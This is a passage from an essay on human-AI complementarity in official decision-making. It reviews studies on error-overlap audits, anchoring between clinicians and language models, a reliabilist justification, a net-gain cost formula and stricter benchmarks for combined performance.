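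The editors of the diagnosis website may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the measured improvement as an upper limit for ordinary practice. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and better models gained less from a physician, so a current model might gain very little.

Before buying an AI system, an agency could test whether it makes different errors from the agency's officials. Amoei and colleagues propose having people first decide a sample of cases unaided, then having the AI decide the same cases and counting who was wrong on which. In their invented hospital example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8%, only the model on 6%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71% of cases, so the clinician and the model are both wrong about twice as often as expected by chance.

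In this example, a second clinician who settled every disagreement correctly would raise accuracy to 98.5%, compared with 92.5% for the model alone and 90.5% for the first clinician alone. The second clinician would have to review 14% of the cases, but would not see the 1.5% that the model and the first clinician both got wrong, at least where they made the same mistake.

Measuring the overlap precisely takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model unless the overlap is clearly less than 1.2 times what chance would produce. With the error rates in the example, a model whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few councils have that many applications with agreed correct answers.

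The independence also disappears easily once one party sees the other's answer. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. In another trial, wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI. Pooling therefore works only if the official and the AI each answer before seeing the other's.

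### Complementarity as a yardstick

If complementarity is so rare, it may be the wrong standard to demand. Ferrario and colleagues object that nobody has a good theory of when it should occur, and that it describes only past results, so an official can't use it to decide whether to follow the advice in a given case. It also measures only overall accuracy, leaving out the time, training and supervision that the improvement requires.

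The proposed answer keeps complementarity and draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. An applicant has reason to accept a decision if the office's way of working with the AI is reliable. Evidence of that reliability includes a record of complementarity, tests on the kinds of cases the office handles, trained staff, and monitoring after each software update.

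On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient. If an AI were always right, no official could improve on it, yet an office that followed it would be perfectly reliable. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice recognition tool nearly always agree. Combining their judgments adds little accuracy, and every extra check delays a court case, so the laboratory has no reason to pursue complementarity for its own sake.

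To take account of the cost, they subtract it from the gain:

net gain = gain over the better of the two − λ × cost.

Here λ is the smallest improvement that the office would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose officials with AI make three fewer errors per 100 cases than officials or the AI alone, whichever does better, and the office wants at least half an error fewer for every extra hour of work. With five extra hours there is a net gain of 0.5, and with eight there is a net loss of 1. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, since organisations might then focus on passing that test and neglect everything else that makes decisions reliable.

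Their answer is reasonable, but it would be hard for public bodies to follow. It relies on a record of past results, which requires knowing the right answers, and a court that detains someone doesn't find out whether detention was right. For such decisions, an office would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as training and monitoring, which is easier to produce but is a weaker sign of whether the decisions are right.

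Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, keep complementarity as the goal and ask how to organise the work to achieve it. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, considers an even stricter version. The usual test compares the combined performance of the human and the AI with that of whichever is better on average. The stricter test compares it with the average result of taking the better of their two answers in each case. Ferrario proves that someone who only chooses between their own answer and the AI's can at best equal this stricter benchmark.

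In the bird experiment, participants scored 90%, which passes the usual test because the better party alone scored 81%. If the errors were independent, the stricter test would require about 95%, and they would fail. The stricter test is therefore useless as a pass mark for yes-or-no decisions. It works better as a measure of how much an office loses by choosing badly between the official's answer and the AI's. By that measure, the bird participants achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain, compared with between a fifth and two-fifths for people given fixed advice on reviews and law school questions.
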